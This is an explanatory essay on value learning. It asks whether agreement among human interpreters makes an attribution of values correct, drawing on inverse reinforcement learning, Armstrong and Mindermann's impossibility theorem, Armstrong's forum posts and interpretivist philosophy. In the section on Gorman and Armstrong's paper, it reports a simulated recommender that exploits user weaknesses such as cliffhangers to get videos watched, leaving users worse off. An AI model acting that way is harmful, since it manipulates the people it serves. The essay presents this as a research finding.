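# Whether agreement among human interpreters makes an attribution of values correct

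## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

An attribution of values is a claim about what a person wants or cares about, based on what that person does or says. People make such claims in daily life, economists make them to work out what car buyers care about, and engineers need them to build machines that should help people who have never written down what help would be. The interpreter is the person, group or computer model that makes the attribution, and the target is the person whose values are in question. Any stretch of behaviour fits many accounts of what the target values. If a colleague leaves every party at nine, for example, she may like her sleep or she may dislike parties. An interpreter who settles on one account has therefore added something that is not in the behaviour.

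### From behaviour to reward

In machine learning, inferring values from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to its worth (in chess, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it, which then describes how much the target values each outcome. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and show that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics.

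Copying what people do is of little use in situations nobody has been in before. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has changed little, so past data could not directly show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated what Danish car owners want and then computed what they would buy under tax rates Denmark had never had. The largest published use of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

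Work of this kind assumes that people choose whatever gives them most of what they want, apart from some randomness. This is probably accurate enough for routes to the airport. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what behaviour can still show about a person's values without this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018).

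One model splits behaviour into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Forgetfulness, short-sightedness, bad arithmetic and every known bias belong to the planner. The target's policy, π, is what the target would do in every situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy when p(R) = π. An observer can see at most the policy, but not p or R.

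In a toy example from Armstrong, an agent repeatedly presses button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X. It then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, which returns it to button 0. This is its entire program. The agent may want to press button 0, with X acting like forced brain surgery. It may instead want to press button 1, with X freeing it from a social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys, so that it always does what it likes. Even an observer who knows the entire program has no grounds for preferring one of these explanations.

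### Cake or salad

Numbers make the problem sharper. Suppose someone picks cake over salad 88% of the time. The usual model of imperfect choice in this field, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of cake as

$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-b\cdot d)}$$

where d is the reward of cake minus the reward of salad, and b is the person's degree of rationality. At b = 0 the person is flipping a coin, and at a very high b the person almost never misses the better option. A probability of 88% requires b·d = 2, and that is all it requires.

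| Reading of the diner | b | d | b·d | Chance of cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake, chooses fairly reliably | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Likes cake far more, chooses less reliably | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Prefers salad, reliably errs | −2 | −1 | 2 | 88% |

Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices reveal the rationality parameter b only in combination with the scale of the rewards. The same ambiguity arises in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies competitive games between players of unknown rationality.

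For a single diner, preferring cake to salad by 1 or by 4 differs only in the choice of units. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this rescaling as harmless because it preserves the order of preferences. But it matters when a host has one slice left and two guests who both pick cake 88% of the time, because their choices don't show which of them likes cake more. Concluding that the diner prefers salad is harmful even with one diner, because a helper who believed it would take the cake away.

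Researchers remove the ambiguity by making assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey of methods that train AI on people's judgements, notes that one can estimate b only with a calibration reward function, which means some rewards must already be known. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on adapting AI models to individual users, requires the weights in the reward to be non-negative and sum to one, which fixes the scale. Pitis adopts the axiom that better options are more likely to be chosen, which makes b positive and so excludes the diner who reliably errs. But Pitis offers the axiom as a rule for designing agents, and no number of observed lunches would establish that it is true of diners.

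More lunches would not help distinguish the three readings, because b·d is exactly 2 in all of them. They would only make the estimate of b·d more precise, with a standard error of about 0.3 after a hundred choices at this rate and about 0.03 after ten thousand. Changing the menu helps a little. If the same person picks cake over soup 73% of the time, b·d for that pair is 1, and provided b stays the same, the gap between cake and salad is twice the gap between cake and soup. But the sign of b is still unknown, and reversing it reverses the whole ranking. If b may also vary from menu to menu (people do take more care over some choices than others), the choices don't determine the ratio of the gaps either.

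### Any reward fits any behaviour

The cake formula describes the whole planner with a single number. If the planner can take any form, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, as they say, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. The diner's behaviour is therefore compatible with valuing cake, salad, or only the colour of the napkins.

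The ambiguity that comes from an unknown planner differs from one that researchers already knew about. Even if the interpreter knows the planner, behaviour in a fixed environment does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", roughly a bonus for being in a given situation that later steps cancel out, so that it never affects a choice. Watching a rational agent in enough different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind that comes from an unknown planner. That kind remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, where the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start and so has no further behaviour to watch.

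Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, reached a similar conclusion by imagining an unrealistically easy version of the task. The interpreter has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was far from solved. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would also reproduce the person's mistakes. The interpreter therefore needs some other way to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

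Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do if it guesses a person's values wrongly. Whatever the assistant does, the person's behaviour leaves open some reward function under which the assistant falls short of the best achievable outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural reply is that scientists always face this problem, since endless theories fit any set of data, and they deal with it by preferring simple ones. An observer could likewise pick the simplest compatible pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the pair out (its Kolmogorov complexity).

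Armstrong and Mindermann show that this allows some very odd pairs of planner and reward, which they call degenerate. In one, the planner follows the policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere, so the diner eats cake purely out of routine and cares about nothing. In another, the planner is greedy, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. That diner is perfectly rational and wants only to follow the policy. Negating both the greedy planner and its reward gives a diner who hates every one of these actions but always does them by mistake.

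They are also cheap to write down. Start with the shortest program for the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgement about what the person wants and where the person slips up. Add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward, and the program now produces the policy. Add another that wraps the policy in a planner which ignores its input, attach a reward of zero, and the result is the diner who cares about nothing. The added instructions have a fixed length, c, however complicated the person may be, so

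$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{reasonable pair}) + c$$

where K is the length of the shortest program. The same kind of construction gives the other degenerate pairs. It also gives the reasonable pair with both signs reversed, in which the person has exactly the opposite values and a planner that is exactly as perverse, and two minus signs take up very little room.

One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character and every other pair is enormous. The result is therefore limited to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has a settled account of what those are. The claim that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones is also a conjecture. The main evidence for it is the amount of detail a reasonable planner would need. In one experiment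 on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a faithful planner has to contain those amounts. This shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and wants plus biases might be the most compact way to generate it.

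The negative result does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were among the simplest, the degenerate pairs and the sign-reversed pair would still lie within c of it in complexity. Someone could choose the pair whose description is a few symbols shorter, but that choice might change with the programming language.

One objection is that this argument proves too much. One can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in an equally silly way, with an empty beginning and laws that list every event, and physicists do not give up on simplicity for that reason. The comparison has some force, because physicists use laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions, and a silly split gives silly answers there. But any compatible split will do for predicting what will in fact happen. An assistant that acts on R cannot fall back on prediction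 in this way, because it needs the split itself.

### What people add

Inferring values from behaviour requires a normative assumption, which chooses between planner and reward pairs that predict exactly the same behaviour. (The definition comes from Armstrong, who restates it in *Normative assumptions*.) Two examples are the assumptions that b is positive and that people mean it when they express regret. First-person reports of wants or feelings do not remove the need for such an assumption, because talking is also behaviour, and the full policy already includes everything the diner would say about cake.

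Looking inside a person's brain might reveal more about their values than behaviour does, but it would still require interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants the money and infers from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker, or she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and infers from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both explanations. If we could see that her decision depended on a calculation about the cards, the first explanation would seem right. But someone would first have to interpret a process in her brain as that calculation.

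Yet people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them as much as to any machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. People share these assumptions only partially, since the same paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Agreement also does not make a shared assumption true, because a population whose members all took b to be negative would agree with one another just as well.

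Armstrong later proposed taking the missing assumptions from the interpretations of behaviour that people share. A great many of these interpretations appear in a language model's pretraining corpus, the text it learns from before any further training. A model trained on this text could learn the shared assumptions, along with any mistakes the writers have in common.

Whether agreement among interpreters is good enough depends on what it is supposed to do. Suppose everyone who watches a diner says that the diner likes cake. On the evidential reading, their agreement is evidence that the attribution is correct, though it can mislead. An independent check would refute this reading if it showed that interpreters agree as readily when they are wrong as when they are right. A check is independent if its errors do not come from the same source as the interpreters' errors.

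The intersubjective standard defines a correct attribution of values as one on which competent interpreters would converge, so there is no further fact about the diner's values for them to miss. If competent interpreters had all the evidence, converged, and were still wrong about someone, even once, the standard would be refuted.

Communities could differ over which behaviour shows what a person values. One might count whatever people pick at an ordinary lunch, while another might count only what they pick after a night's thought and attribute other choices to appetite. On the conventionalist standard, "likes cake" is correct because the community's practice counts the diner's behaviour as showing a liking for cake, though the practice could have been different. This standard would fail if everyone in a community could follow the practice faithfully and still be wrong about what the diner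 likes.

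## Armstrong's proposal to use the readings people share

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed finding out which assumptions people share when they interpret each other and giving those assumptions to a machine. He developed the proposal in a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong.

*Humans interpreting humans* gives three examples of interpretations that most people accept. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry at you. Someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The person who threw the punch or told the secret would usually agree. But the behaviour always fits some other account too. If a man spends the rent money in a bar at midnight, drink may have damaged his planner, or it may have changed his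 reward function, so that he is planning well for what he now wants. Most people would choose the first account without examining his brain or noticing that they had made a choice.

Armstrong explains this by saying that "natural selection is lazy". Different people use the same mental machinery to assess each other, and each person also uses it to assess themselves. So your view of yourself, my view of you and a third person's view of you tend to agree. Armstrong grants that the agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures, between individuals and within one individual. He then turns this agreement into the normative assumption that one human's models of another human's preferences and rationality are "informative" of that other human's preferences and rationality.

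Armstrong's examples are easy, and he gives no measurements of how far the agreement extends. A commenter pointed out that even "angry" is ambiguous, because the shouting could be a friend's passing tantrum, a joke, a performance or the start of an attempt to kill someone.

Programmers already rely on such assumptions, often without realising it. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes a company that wants less clickbait on its site. Its programmers collect examples, train a network to find similar posts, label the clear cases by hand, and retrain. They could build a dog detector the same way, but here every label includes a judgement about what users want, because clickbait is roughly something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Armstrong thinks the programmers can largely rely on their own judgement, because their assumptions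 are so similar to the users', and that for now there may be no other way. But he warns them to look out for cases where users would disagree, and to expect bad results when they apply the assumptions to new kinds of material.

Armstrong's most optimistic statement of the idea is in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, which returns to Alice, the poker player who calls Bob's bet out of either greed or love. Her behaviour away from the table, such as how she responds when Bob flirts or what she tells her closest friends, would settle which it is, but only for an observer who already assumes that she works as people do. An Alice who wants Bob could behave in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money, so no observation of her behaviour can rule her out. We dismiss her because she doesn't fit our models of what humans are like. Armstrong concluded that learning values is "impossible in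 theory, but doable in practice", because "we just need to extract the normative assumptions that humans are already making". Extracting those assumptions turned out to be harder than "just" implies.

### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong had earlier tried a single assumption of this kind, that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward. In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and afterwards says "I'm happy with my gift" if it was the sword or "I'm unhappy with my gift" if it was the iPhone.

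The reward has four weights, any of which may be negative. The first, α, is how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone. The second, β, is how much the person likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift. The weights γ and δ add to that liking when the gift is the sword and the iPhone, respectively. Armstrong considers only two planners, a rational one that always picks the best option and an anti-rational one that always picks the worst.

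After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy", and after the iPhone it is worth β + δ more. The words this person chose therefore require

$$\gamma \ge -\beta \ge \delta \ \text{ (rational)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma \le -\beta \le \delta \ \text{ (anti-rational)}$$

The weight α appears in neither condition, because the gift was picked at random and, without a further assumption, the words are only sounds that the person likes or dislikes making. The regret assumption gives the words a meaning, and so requires α to be at least zero. All four readings below fit what the person said.

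| Planner | Prefers | Wants to say after getting the sword | Survives the regret assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | "Happy" | Yes |
| Rational | iPhone | "Happy" | No |
| Anti-rational | Sword | "Unhappy" | Yes |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | "Unhappy" | No |

The anti-rational person who survives wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but lies so badly that they reveal the truth every time.

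To rule out this reading, Armstrong lets the person influence the odds. Someone who works to get the sword, and then says they are happy with it, cannot be getting everything backwards. They might still be sensible about obtaining swords and perverse in what they say, but that combination takes longer to describe, so a preference for simplicity now counts against it. If the pattern holds over many rounds, the most likely reading is that the person is rational and likes swords.

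This works only if expressions of regret are always reliable, which they are not. For example, people tell a beloved but formal relative that they are happy with all sorts of presents. With a long list of exceptions, the assumption is no longer simple, and the machine again has trouble telling a complicated error from a value. Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret they or others expressed in a given situation was likely to be genuine. This would already use people's readings of each other.

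### Evidence or definition

Armstrong gives two different accounts of normative assumptions. When he discusses regret, he says they are neither correct nor incorrect, because nobody can deduce them from observation. They are part of the procedure that defines a person's reward, so we can only ask whether they define it well "according to our judgment". Yet he also describes a normative assumption as an extra update to the probabilities of two pairs of planner and reward, which treats it like evidence. And the polite recipient is a problem for the regret assumption only if there is a fact about what he really wanted, whatever he told his relative.

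*Humans interpreting humans* treats the models people share as evidence about human values, which suggests that there are values for those models to be right or wrong about. Armstrong also says that his own model of human preferences was "correct" for an imaginary agent for whom anchoring is a bias, but not for another for whom it is a preference. In the comments on the Alice post, however, he says that the way people infer values is part of the definition of human values, which "don't exist in the world" for a machine to learn directly.

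Armstrong goes furthest in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, from August 2019. He argues that an agent's having certain preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that people instinctively share. On his view, an AI with every video feed on Earth and perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude that humans are fully rational and not be wrong. A commenter objected that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a plain fact about a person. We can assign lower numbers to hotter temperatures, the commenter added, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong answered that an outside observer would find no specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for us to have them in a subjective sense, which our empathy and self-reflection help to define.

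In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* (September 2020), Armstrong again wrote about errors. People use their shared machinery to read other humans "somewhat correctly", but it also leads them to see motives in the weather and the stock market. If we met aliens, each side would probably read the other's motives in ways the other would find incorrect. In that example, the standard for a correct reading is the target's own opinion, rather than agreement among observers or a fact that everyone might miss.

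The explanation from lazy evolution affects the two accounts differently. If agreement is evidence, the explanation weakens it. Suppose there are two equally likely readings of a person, and each of ten friends picks the correct one 80% of the time. If all ten agree and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of their reading are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If they share so much machinery that they always err together, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one friend. Real friends are somewhere in between. Shared machinery gives some reason to expect a reading to match what the target would say on reflection, because the target uses it too, but both the reading and the target's answer could be wrong.

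"Informative" is also too weak a word. A friend who always says "salad" when the truth is "cake" is informative to anyone who knows to reverse the answer. Armstrong presumably means that people are roughly right about each other. That stronger assumption lets us tell whether the diner's choices reflect their preferences or the opposite, which we could not tell from the choices alone.

If shared readings instead define a person's values, the readers' common ancestry is not a problem, and nobody needs to show that the readings are accurate. But it is then hard to explain what mistake people make when they all misjudge someone.

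### The same problem one level up

Under the Alice post, a commenter asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer each other's values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong replied that the method, once learned, could be used to find any human's values, whereas after learning one person's values you would still know nothing about the next person's. The commenter agreed that this could save computation but thought it made the problem no easier conceptually, because people's methods of inference are exactly as hard to identify as their preferences.

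Suppose a spectator at the poker table watches Alice call and says, "She's after the money." The remark is itself behaviour. The spectator may honestly think that Alice wants money, or may think that she is in love and be covering for her. Any account of how the spectator reads Alice will fit the remark, given a suitable account of how the spectator turns readings into remarks. To learn the spectator's method, a machine therefore needs a normative assumption about the spectator. If it takes that assumption from a second spectator, it needs another about the second spectator.

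Armstrong conceded that his sentence about extraction was "somewhat poorly phrased" and agreed that extracting people's normative assumptions is no easier than extracting what he called their proto-preferences. A proto-preference is a partial model of a situation, real or imagined, in which the person labels some action or outcome as better or worse than another. But he didn't think that extracting these was insoluble, and he proposed doing it by looking inside the person's head. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes algorithms that produce the same actions but seem to us to have different preferences, so the inside of an algorithm can hold information that its behaviour lacks. Armstrong acknowledged that using this information still requires assuming that the labels inside correspond to what the person wants.

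The commenter found this usefully specific and said it was the approach to learning values that they were then most optimistic about. But they objected that someone who imagines what a friend wants is running a small model of the friend, including the friend's labels, and a scanner would have to distinguish those labels from the person's own. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't do this within ten years. Armstrong said he was "pretty sure" that neuroscience could establish some things, such as whether people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias, but admitted that this was then close to science fiction.

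A commenter on the clickbait post suggested that even a perfect scanner might not be enough. For example, one chess program might pick the move with the highest score, while a second reverses the sign of every score and picks the lowest. If the second program runs on a computer whose circuits store positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, the same wires light up in exactly the same pattern as in the first. This activity can be described as a program that wants to win or as one that wants to lose and always errs. The commenter concluded that reward functions belong to our models and that we should look to felt experience instead, since misery is bad in itself. Armstrong wrote in 2020 that even an agent's full algorithm would not be enough to deduce its reward or its rationality.

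### Labels instead of machinery

A machine might not need to recover the method if it can learn from the method's results. A commenter on the 2020 post imagined a new factory worker shadowing a colleague, Alice. A few times a day, Alice says that the Big Machine is "flooping" and whacks it. Nobody defines the word, but the worker gradually learns that flooping usually goes with a certain noise, a loose belt or a gear out of place. The commenter argued that aliens with enough labelled examples of "wants to take a walk" and "wants to be accepted" could likewise form a concept of wanting that overlaps with ours, except in odd cases. Armstrong objected that doorknobs (the commenter's other example) exist in the world, whereas motivations are interpretations we put on agents.

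The commenter seems to be right on the practical question. A machine can learn which jokes an audience will laugh at without anyone deciding whether funniness exists in the world. The theorem still applies to the labels, and the commenter didn't claim otherwise. The people who supply the labels have done the interpreting, and whoever trains the machine assumes that they mean what they say. The programmer supplies that second assumption rather than extracting it, and it stops the regress of spectators.

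Armstrong's own later formulation is close to this. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) write that learning human values must be at least "semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labelled data points. Some of these assumptions come from the shared human theory of mind, people's everyday grasp of what others think and want. The example is again the red-faced man, now shouting insults, and the assumption is that his anger "is not a positive thing". Such assumptions seem so trivial that programmers may build them in without noticing. But shared readings are now only one source of assumptions among several. Other assumptions settle conflicts within a person (moral values might outrank tastes), remove unconscious prejudices, or extend preferences to unexpected situations. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would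 be far too complex to write by hand, and expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the AI does and revise. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests a shortcut, having an AI take a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

The 2022 paper also describes a risk that bears on the original proposal. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Some of the user's features represent preferences, such as genre, and others represent weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. A system that is given both, and is designed only to get the video watched to the end, succeeds about 77% of the time and leaves the user about 2.4 points worse off, on the paper's scale, than doing something else would. A system that picks what the user would most enjoy gets the video watched to the end only about 46% of the time but leaves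 the user about 3 points better off. The sizes of these effects depend on a formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose. Still, people's models of each other cover weaknesses as well as preferences, so a machine that had those models would also have the information it needed to exploit the weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly, rather than learn people's biases first and then deduce their values from behaviour.

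Even a large set of labels covers only some of what people care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people value far more than their actions can show, and that a machine could infer some of a person's values from that person's other values, because human values have a rational structure. Armstrong had moved towards a related problem by September 2022. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described his work at the company Aligned AI on extending concepts to new situations.

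### Present opinion and considered opinion

The commenter on the Alice post had a second objection, which labels do not answer. Suppose I think you have values X, but you actually have values Y, and I would realise this if I thought about it for longer. A machine that learns how I currently interpret you will conclude X. To reach Y, it would also have to know how my thinking is limited. This is the original problem of separating people's mistakes from their aims, applied to the interpreter.

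Armstrong asked what it meant to say that someone "actually" has values Y. The commenter had no full definition, but said it sometimes works to define Y as what they would conclude after reflecting for a long time with plenty of information. They admitted that this definition doesn't help the person doing the reflecting. They still rejected any AI that would act as if someone had values X just because people's current models imply it, since those models may rest on bad information or incoherent philosophy.

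Armstrong took the underlying fear to be that a machine built around people's current preferences would stop moral improvement, and said he shared it. He answered that the machine should also count people's preferences about their own preferences, and distant ones such as wanting everyone to live a happy and worthwhile life. He was very reluctant to discard any preference entirely, and would rather give overruled ones a very low weight.

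This deals with targets whose momentary wishes are poor, but not with interpreters who misread them. If everyone at an office thinks a shy colleague is cold, a machine that has learned to read people as the office does will misread what she wants, and probably also what she wishes she wanted. A further comment gave a better reply, that a machine could extract the method from a human brain and run it for a long time, and might eventually arrive at Y even though the person it came from would now say X. But the machine would then be following what people would agree on after long reflection, and their present agreement about the red-faced man would be only its starting point.

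## Philosophers' ideal interpreter and the intersubjective standard

Interpretivism holds that to want something is to be a person whom a suitable interpreter would read as wanting it. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, two American philosophers of mind, held roughly this view of beliefs and desires in general. It is the strongest case for the intersubjective standard because it comes with reasons for thinking that competent people would be missing nothing if they had all the evidence about someone, reflected on it for as long as they liked, and agreed on what that person wants. Most of the debate is about belief, but interpretivists usually mean to cover desires as well.

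### Reading a stranger from scratch

Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter" who arrives among people whose language she has never heard. She can't work out what a man's words mean or what he believes without already knowing the other. She doesn't know what he wants either. If he reaches for a stone whenever a rabbit appears, he may be hungry, or he may think rabbits are dangerous and want to be safe. As her one clue, Davidson allows her to see when a speaker holds a sentence to be true, even before she knows what it means.

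The interpreter starts with the principle of charity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson* explains, this means assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly coherent, and that his simplest beliefs are mostly true and are about the things that cause them. If he makes the same sound whenever a rabbit runs past, she guesses that the sound is about rabbits. She tests the guess against what he says next, corrects her account of his beliefs, uses that to improve her translation, and repeats the process until the account and the translation fit together. She may drop any particular guess but must keep the principle of charity, because without it she could not interpret anyone.

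Charity is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong was looking for. It excludes the reading on which the diner wants salad and always picks cake by mistake, because that reading makes the diner's choices unintelligible. Armstrong relied on the fact that people happen to share their mental machinery, but Davidson's defence of charity does not depend on evolution. As Curry (2020) explains in *Interpretivism and norms*, Davidson held that the reading which makes a person most intelligible as a rational agent determines what that person believes. On this view, a creature that nobody could read as mostly rational would have no beliefs or desires at all.

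Davidson also argued that thought requires interaction with other people. When a child says "cow" as a cow walks by, the causes of the word include the cow, the light on the child's retina, and events that happened before there were any cows. Nothing about the child alone determines which of these causes the word is about. A teacher who responds both to the cow and to the child's word picks out the cow as the cause they share. Davidson called this triangulation. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), he argued that knowledge of one's own mind, of other minds and of the world depend on one another, and that none reduces to the others. He concluded that a community of minds supplies the measure of all things, and that it makes no sense to seek a more ultimate standard.

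Davidson argued that people get the idea of an objective truth, which they can be right or wrong about, by communicating with each other. It doesn't follow that we can find out what people value by taking a vote, since a whole village could still mistake a painted horse for a cow. Davidson thought that when two interpreters disagree about what someone believes, they have to suppose that one of them is mistaken.

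The argument is also weaker for desires than for beliefs. The interpreter and the stranger can both look at the rabbit, and either can correct a mistaken belief by checking it. They can both look at a slice of cake too, but that tells her only what his desire is about, if he has one, and not how strong it is. Under the principle of charity, she then treats him as "a lover of the good", in Davidson's phrase, using her own judgment of what is good.

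### Karl and the physical facts

Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to work with, but Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives his interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl. These facts include the state of each particle in Karl's body, his whole history, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. From them she has to find out what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that behaviour-only programmes have gradually fallen out of favour and that programmes like Lewis's have replaced them.

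Even with all the physical facts about Karl, Lewis needs principles to infer Karl's mental states. He lists six, and two bear most directly on desire. By his version of charity, Karl should have roughly the same basic values as we do, so that most differences between his desires and ours come from differences in belief. "Roughly" allows for the effects of upbringing, such as a taste for raw eel. By the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis expected someone to complain that this uses our own opinion to judge what Karl ought to desire, and he answered, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

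All six principles come from common sense. Lewis thought that people's shared platitudes about persons define what a desire is, and that using specialised science to define it would be changing the subject. So agreement matters only in fixing the concept. The physical facts about Karl then determine whether he has a given desire, whatever anyone concludes about him. Lewis says he is asking how the facts determine Karl's desires, not how anyone could discover them. He uses an all-knowing interpreter to dramatise this question, but is willing to leave her out.

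The three philosophers disagree about whether two rival readings of a person could both be good. Davidson compared acceptable alternatives to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. He thought there is a correct answer where readings really conflict. Dennett thought two readings could predict someone's behaviour equally well over the long run and still disagree on crucial cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He expected this indeterminacy to be negligible in practice. Lewis accepted ties where no reading fits well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if someone proved that two different readings fit every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we had not found all the constraints.

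Dennett thought the correct reading is the one that predicts best. If prediction were his only test, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would leave him with many ties, because all its pairs of planner and reward predict exactly the same behaviour. But his interpreter also assumes from the start that people are fairly rational, which rules out the perverse pairs, and Lewis can reject them on the same ground. Lewis himself, however, calls his claim about perfect ties a credo. It amounts to a promise to keep adding constraints, which does not show that common sense contains enough of them to leave only one reading.

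### Tracking and settling

Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, put the interpretivist claim into a single formula. Byrne states it for belief, and the version for desire is:

$$x \text{ wants } p \iff \text{a suitable interpreter, if there were one, would attribute to } x \text{ the desire for } p$$

The formula has to hold a priori, meaning that it follows from the concept of wanting, regardless of how lucky or skilled actual interpreters are. Philosophers call such a concept judgement-dependent.

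Judgements can track a fact or settle it. A jury's verdict is meant to track whether the defendant took the money, and it settles whether he is a convicted thief. Careless jurors may convict someone who took nothing. A perfect jury would convict someone if and only if they took money, but its verdicts still wouldn't be what made it true that they took it. The formula for desire is likewise compatible with interpreters who only track what people want. Byrne points out that neither side of the formula is more basic than the other. An interpretivist who thinks that judgements settle what people want has to add that claim. The a priori guarantee makes the claim tempting, because it would be strange for a concept to guarantee a perfect match between judgements and a separate fact.

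Byrne adopts the philosopher Crispin Wright's restriction that a suitable interpreter can't be defined as someone with whatever it takes to get the answer right, because that would make the formula true of everything. For example, a star has planets if and only if an astronomer with whatever it takes to be right about planets would say so, but that doesn't mean astronomers' judgments determine whether the star has planets.

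### A woman whose friends all misread her

Every answer to the question of who counts as a suitable interpreter seems to fail. Philosophers now call this problem Byrne's dilemma. Krzysztof Poslajko gave it this form in 2020, drawing on Byrne's objections.

Suppose Ruth, a widow, wants to sell the family house and move to a flat by the sea. She has told nobody, because she believes her daughter is counting on the house. She repaints the hall and prunes the roses so that the place will fetch a good price if the chance ever comes. Her friends see this work and all say that she wants to stay.

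If a suitable interpreter is an ordinary person, Ruth's friends qualify. They would attribute to her the desire to stay, so by the formula she has it. But she doesn't, so the formula is false. Anyone who keeps the formula has to say that the friends cannot be mistaken, and Poslajko (2023), in *Folk psychological models and the metaphysics of belief*, objects that this conflicts with the fact that people often are. Moving from one interpreter to a majority doesn't help much, because a friend could then be wrong only by disagreeing with the rest, and in this case all the friends are wrong together.

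Perhaps the interpreter has to be better than Ruth's friends, like Byrne's "Homely Interpreter", who uses everyday methods but never misapplies them, has unlimited concentration, and can watch people through hidden cameras. This interpreter would probably still see a woman looking after a house she loves. Byrne's own example is a walker who glimpses a rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of it, and forgets it before the walk is over. The walker believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but nothing the walker did shows this. If a rabbit hunter had come along and asked, the walker's answer would have shown it.

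The interpreter therefore needs to know what people would do as well as what they do, for example that Ruth would ring an estate agent the same afternoon if the daughter took a job abroad. Byrne objects that ordinary observers and anthropologists don't have much of this knowledge, so an interpreter who does is engaged in a different activity from theirs. Poslajko likewise objects that an interpreter this ideal has too little in common with real interpreters to help explain how they interpret.

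Even with this knowledge, the interpreter would need the right assumptions, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, everything Ruth would ever do is compatible with her wanting to stay and being perverse about houses. If the right assumptions are whichever ones give the true answer about Ruth, the formula is a tautology. If they are a definite list, such as Lewis's six principles, the formula has some content, but then the list and the facts determine the answer without the interpreter.

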